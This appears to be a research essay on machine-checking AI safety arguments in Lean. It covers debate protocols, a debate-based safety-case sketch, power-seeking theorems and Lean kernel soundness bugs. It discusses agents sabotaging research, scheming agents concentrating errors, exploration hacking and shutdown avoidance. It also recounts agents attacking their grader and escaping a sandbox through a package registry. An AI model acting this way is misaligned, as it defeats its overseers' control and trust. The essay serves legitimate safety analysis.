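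Safety cases also contain vague terms, such as "acceptably safe", "sufficient control" and "severe harm". A translator can keep such a term as an uninterpreted predicate, which preserves the vagueness but leaves the proof with little content. Or it can define the term, as the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case did with "severe harm", but this adds a commitment the author didn't make. Either choice may be reasonable, but the people responsible for the case should make it. A language model that chooses for them should at least report the choice.

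### What nobody has measured on safety cases

Researchers already use language models on assurance cases for tasks other than translation into logic. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) is about automatically reviewing GSN cases, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) is about grading the defeaters that models write. No experiment seems to have measured how often a language model or a person mistranslates a safety case or a philosophical argument.

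The results on other texts give only a rough idea of what to expect with safety cases. The recent success with textbook mathematics may not carry over, because mathematical terms have agreed definitions that Lean's library already contains, while a translator of a safety case has to invent most of the vocabulary. The everyday logic problems are closer in this respect, but they are short and have known answers, and the models that Kim and colleagues tested on them are now old. The contracts are closest in style to safety cases, and even trained annotators disagreed about one label in five on them.

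Cornish and colleagues' method would be a sensible start. Researchers could take published safety arguments, break one step in each, have current models translate both versions, and count how often the broken step is still broken in the translation. They would need people to agree on which translations are faithful, and examples labelled this way are scarce even for software. According to *claimcheck*, the existing collections consist of deliberately damaged translations. A model could do well at detecting this damage and still miss the errors that translators make by accident.

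## Machine-checked theorems about alignment methods, and trust in the checker

Some arguments about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, depend on a mathematical theorem. Theorems are easier to check with a prover than the prose of most safety cases, because their terms already have exact definitions. But applying such a theorem to a real system in a safety case requires premises that nobody has proved.

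### Debate before a limited judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a training method called *debate* in 2018. Two AIs argue about a question in front of a human judge, and the winner gets the reward. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge may be able to settle questions that would take them far too long to work through alone.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved a version of this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They describe a task as a set of instructions, M, that takes T steps, some of which require human judgement. In their example, M is a plan for reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and one instruction is to leave out studies with clear flaws. They define the correct answer as the one M gives, which is what people would conclude if they carried out the whole plan.

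People don't always agree, so the theorem treats each human answer as random, with a fixed probability of "yes" for each question. M must say yes with a probability above 2/3 when the right answer is yes, and below 1/3 when it is no. Alice argues for yes, Bob argues for no, and Vera is the judge:

```
for each step of M:
    Alice states p, the probability that the next bit is 1
    if Bob accepts p:  a random draw makes the bit 1 with probability p
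    if Bob objects:    Vera tests p against human answers, and the debate ends
if Bob never objects, the last bit is the verdict
```

Suppose Alice leaves out a caffeine study and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, Vera asks many people this one question. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

The theorem also assumes that M is not too sensitive to the human answers. M is *K-Lipschitz* if replacing the source of answers O with any other source O′ changes M's result by less than K times the largest change on a single question:

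```
| P(M says yes, using O) − P(M says yes, using O′) |
      <  K × (largest difference between O and O′ on any question)
```

Given these assumptions, the theorem guarantees the following, where *l* is the length of a question:

| | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| An honest debater's running time | on the order of K²T log T |
| Vera's running time | on the order of K² + *l* log T |
| Human judgements Vera needs | on the order of K² |
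| If the right answer is yes | an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does |
| If the right answer is no | an honest Bob wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever Alice does |

The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power. A success rate of 3/5 is enough, because repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict improves any rate above 1/2. About 130 repetitions raise the success rate from 60% to 99%.

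The proof uses the condition on K twice. The first use is for an honest Alice, whose estimates are always slightly off. Running M with slightly wrong probabilities amounts to running it with a slightly different source of answers, so the condition keeps the change in the result below 1/150. Allowing for unlucky samples, she still wins with probability about 0.63. The second use is for a dishonest Alice, who can tell a big lie at one step or small lies at many. Bob will object to a big lie and Vera will probably catch it, and the condition on K limits the total effect of small ones.

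K can be large for tasks that matter to a safety reviewer. Suppose M approves a system only if people say yes to each of 1,000 questions. M always approves if they are certain to say yes every time, but only 37% of the time if the probability of a yes drops to 99.9% per question. A change of 0.001 has shifted the result by 0.63, so K is above 600 and K² is about 400,000. Asking all 1,000 questions would take less work. When the answers are clear-cut, asking each question several times and taking the majority answer would make M much less sensitive. The theorem describes how the work grows, not the total amount. Even with K = 1, the paper's protocol has Vera collect nearly 20 million answers about a disputed step.

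### What the Lean version proves

Irving formalized this theorem in Lean, mainly to learn the language, and called the paper "just a baby step" when announcing the result (Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*). According to the project's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the files contain:

- definitions of random computations that can put questions to an outside source, and of the Lipschitz condition;
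- the protocol and the honest strategies;
- proofs that the honest side wins with the required probability, for both possible answers;
- a count of the questions that each player asks.

The Lean theorems don't cover memory, or any part of the running time except the questions asked. In the paper, the debaters produce the random draws jointly, through copies of themselves that can't communicate. The Lean version assumes an outside source of randomness instead, so it doesn't verify that step. Its Lipschitz condition is slightly easier to meet, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. The constants also differ, and the paper advises trusting the Lean ones when in doubt.

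### The theorem inside a safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what else a developer would have to show. Their imagined system is an AI agent that does research in an offline datacentre for, say, 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The developer then resets the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The case rests on four claims:

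1. Training has brought the debaters close to a *global equilibrium*, where neither could do better with any other strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the agent is in use.
4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

A theorem about debate can support part of claim 1, that good strategies exist which don't need an infeasible amount of computation, and part of claim 2, that the debate gives nearly the same answers as M. The sketch requires a proof of both parts.

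Irving's Lean proof can't simply fill those places, because the sketch relies on a newer protocol. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) set out that protocol a month after the sketch. In it, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and Bob gives each a probability. The protocol is designed to defeat *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. The 2023 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that an honest debater can carry out all T steps of M, so it doesn't apply to tasks too long for the debater to complete.

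Neither theorem reaches the following claims:

| Claim | Support in the sketch |
|---|---|
| Training can find the equilibrium in a realistic time. | weak evidence from much simpler games |
| Training has settled down. | further training brings little gain, and the outputs look reasonable |
| The models did not avoid good strategies to keep training from reinforcing them ("exploration hacking"). | research ideas, but no known method |
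| M's answers are mostly true. | theoretical arguments, trial debates and checks for known human biases |
| Small errors in the probabilities don't change M's answers. | none yet |
| The error rate doesn't drift in use. | continued training, with a debate about every answer and action |
| A few errors can't do serious harm. | analysis of possible attacks, resets and repeated debates about each paper |

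The claim about small errors is similar to the condition on K, so formalizing the 2023 theorem had already revealed this kind of premise. If the claim is false, the newer protocol loses more usefulness than safety, because it returns no answer when the result is too sensitive.

The claim that M's answers are true could fail if a debater uses a word in different senses in different subclaims, as with "bank" in Graydon's Prolog program. A judge who sees only one subclaim wouldn't notice the change in meaning.

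Claim 4 needs more than the sketch's calculation of the expected number of bad actions. Suppose that the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, that 1% of them are bad on average, and that sabotage requires 20 bad actions in a run. The expected number is 10, and if errors are independent, a run reaches 20 about 0.3% of the time. But a scheming agent with the same 1% average could take 20 bad actions in half its runs and none in the rest. The argument therefore needs a premise about how errors cluster, and a prover would reject the proof without it.

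*How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 paper, objects that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. The point about ability doesn't quite fit the 2023 theorem, which lets the dishonest debater have far more computing power. The point about truthfulness does apply, because the theorem guarantees that an honest debater would usually win, and claim 1 has to establish that training produces one. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch.

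### A theorem on the side of danger

Theorems also appear in arguments that AI is dangerous. In *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain sense, most goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates their results in a simplified form where every act has one definite outcome.

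The theorem is about a world with finitely many states. Each state has a reward, and a reward *t* steps in the future counts for γᵗ of its value, where γ is less than 1. Each way of acting has a *visit record*, which lists how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted in the same way. The theorem covers only records that are uniquely best under some reward function. A set of records A *contains a copy* of a set B if swapping some pairs of states turns every record in B into a record in A.

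> **Theorem.** Suppose acts *a* and *b* lead to states that the agent can't reach by any third act, and the visit records available after *a* contain a copy of those available after *b*. Take any γ and any probability distribution over finitely many reward functions. Among the distributions we get by permuting the states, at least as many make *a* more likely than *b* to be optimal as make *b* more likely than *a*.

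For example, suppose *b* switches the agent off for good, and *a* takes it to a state A, from which it can move to B and back or stay in either. The states Off, A and B have rewards 1, 2 and 3 in one of six possible orders (the starting state's reward doesn't affect the choice). If γ is above ½, switching off is best in the two orders where Off has 3, and carrying on is best in the other four. If γ is below ½, each choice is best in three orders, because the agent discounts later rewards so heavily that getting 2 at every step is better than getting 1 first and 3 from then on.

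This is why the theorem uses "at least as many". Thorstad's wording does too, but the accompanying formula uses "more", which makes the theorem false because any set of options contains a copy of itself. Someone who tried to prove the formula in Lean would quickly find the error.

### Why the risk argument needs more

The argument that AI might permanently disempower humanity depends on what Thorstad calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, the claim that many kinds of intelligent agent would probably pursue certain goals so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. This is much stronger than the claim that power would be useful to those agents. For example, money is useful for many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other things matter too.

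Thorstad finds three gaps between the theorem and this claim. One is that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as seeking control over people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents that value the distant future would gather resources at others' expense.

The threat may also be easy to remove. Suppose we replace the single "off" state with a large network of linked states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where the agent can only count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that the agent will tend to go there. If adding Dreamland would not make a real AI safe, then counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

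The last gap is that an agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little about it from the fact that most permutations of those values would favour some act. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

A defender of the theorem could answer that it shifts the burden of proof. Designers who pick rewards blindly have no grounds to expect an agent that accepts shutdown, so a developer has to explain why its own training does better. Thorstad (2024) nearly grants this in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, allowing that such results may show that designers must use some judgement. The reply works well against a developer who offers no evidence about training, since reviewers of a safety case presume that the system is unsafe, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. A developer also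 can't cite Thorstad's criticism as evidence of safety, because a bad argument for danger may still have a true conclusion.

Thorstad also expects capable models to learn enough about morality from training, and reports that GPT-4o refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what an agent will do during a task. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) recounts how about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test, and the attack was very far from disempowering humanity.

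Here is an outline of the whole argument in Lean, without the definitions and the proof of the theorem:

```
theorem counting : MostRewardsFavourStayingOn := ...   -- proved

axiom training  : MostRewardsFavourStayingOn → Likely AvoidsShutdown
axiom resources : Likely AvoidsShutdown → Likely SeeksResources
axiom scale     : Likely SeeksResources → Likely SeeksControlOfHumanity

theorem risk : Likely SeeksControlOfHumanity :=
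  scale (resources (training counting))
```

Lean would accept `risk`, and its list of axioms would include `training`, `resources` and `scale`. Thorstad's objection about permutations applies to `training`, and the other objections apply to `resources` and `scale`. All the mathematics is in the theorem of Turner and colleagues, which nobody disputes and which would not be on the list because it has a proof.

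### Bugs in the checker

Trusting a proof in Lean also requires trusting the kernel that checks it. Because the kernel is small, a careful person can read all of it, and another programmer can write a second one from the same rules. But the kernel depends on other software, including GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers. Since September 2026, Lean has required a recent version of GMP because bugs in older versions could make Lean's results wrong.

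In 2026 people using AI found several *soundness bugs*, which let someone prove a false statement, and therefore any statement:

| Fixed | Fault | How it came to light | Other ways of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A malicious program running alongside the kernel could trick it. | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | The recommended check for untrusted proofs was unaffected. |
| 28 July | The kernel skipped a check on some nested data types. | a false proof made with AI assistance | The separate checker nanoda did not have the bug. |
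| September | The kernel's answer to a question could depend on what it had been asked before. | OpenAI's models | nanoda caught both known exploits. |
| September | The kernel let some malformed terms through. | OpenAI's models | nanoda accepted the false proof too. |
| September | A counter in Lean's memory management could overflow. | OpenAI's models | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected. |

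The release notes give the details (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026; *Lean 4.34.0*, 2026). The bug fixed on 28 July attracted the most attention. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (skybrian) quotes the developers' account. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, with no `sorry`. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug, and the developers released a fix within an hour.

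Bugs outside the kernel can mislead people too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's blue ticks next to a nonsensical proof of the theorem. A bug in a function that cuts up strings caused this.

According to the September notes, the three bugs fixed that month needed specially constructed input, so they matter for proofs from an untrusted source and not for people checking their own work. An AI rewarded whenever the kernel accepts its proof should count as an untrusted source, even if its developer is using it. Kang and Kim report that the agents in the July incident attacked the program that graded them before they attacked anything else.

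### Checking the proof again

Users can re-check a proof by exporting it in a simple format and running it through an independently written kernel. Lean's recommended procedure for possibly dishonest proofs uses a tool called comparator, but some of the 2026 bugs got past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

A second checker helps most against accidental errors, because two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place, though this does happen, as with the malformed terms in September. A hostile author can also target both checkers. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit the July bug in Lean and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Anyone relying on re-checking therefore needs up-to-date versions of both. The Lean Language Reference promises investment in more independent checkers.

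### Why Lean cannot prove its own consistency

Even a kernel without bugs would leave one assumption, that the rules it implements are consistent. One might hope to prove this in Lean itself. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out for any consistent system T that has mechanically checkable proofs and contains enough arithmetic. The proof runs roughly like this:

1. Gödel constructed a sentence G that is equivalent, in T, to "T does not prove G".
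2. If T proved G, T could also confirm that this proof exists, because checking a proof is a finite calculation. T would then prove both "T proves G" and "T does not prove G". So if T is consistent, it doesn't prove G.
3. T contains enough arithmetic to carry out step 2 itself. It therefore proves "if T is consistent, then T does not prove G", which amounts to "if T is consistent, then G".
4. If T also proved "T is consistent", it would prove G. By step 2, a consistent T can't do that.

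A stronger system can prove that T is consistent, but then we have to trust the stronger system. T's inability to prove its own consistency matters less than it may seem, because such a proof would not reassure us. An inconsistent system can prove everything, including that it is consistent.

Kang and Kim explain why a safety proof in a theory T requires only that T be consistent. Suppose T proves that no input ever makes a program misbehave, but the statement is false. Then some particular input makes the program misbehave after some number of steps. T can prove this by following the run, so it proves a contradiction. So if T is consistent, the program is safe, at least as the formulas define "safe". Every proof in T relies on this one assumption, which logicians have studied for a century. The premises of a safety case, by contrast, are new each time, and often only a few people have looked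 at them.

Errors in the proof checker and errors in a safety case's premises also come to light very differently. Anyone could run Gopinathan's short proof of `False` and see that Lean had a bug. No such test exists for "the models did not avoid good strategies in training" or "the list of hazards is complete". In Kang and Kim's account of the July incident, OpenAI had tested the agents' sandbox assuming that its package registry only fetched software. The registry could also send requests to other servers, and the agents got out through it. A formal proof that nothing could escape from the sandbox as OpenAI's engineers understood it would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.
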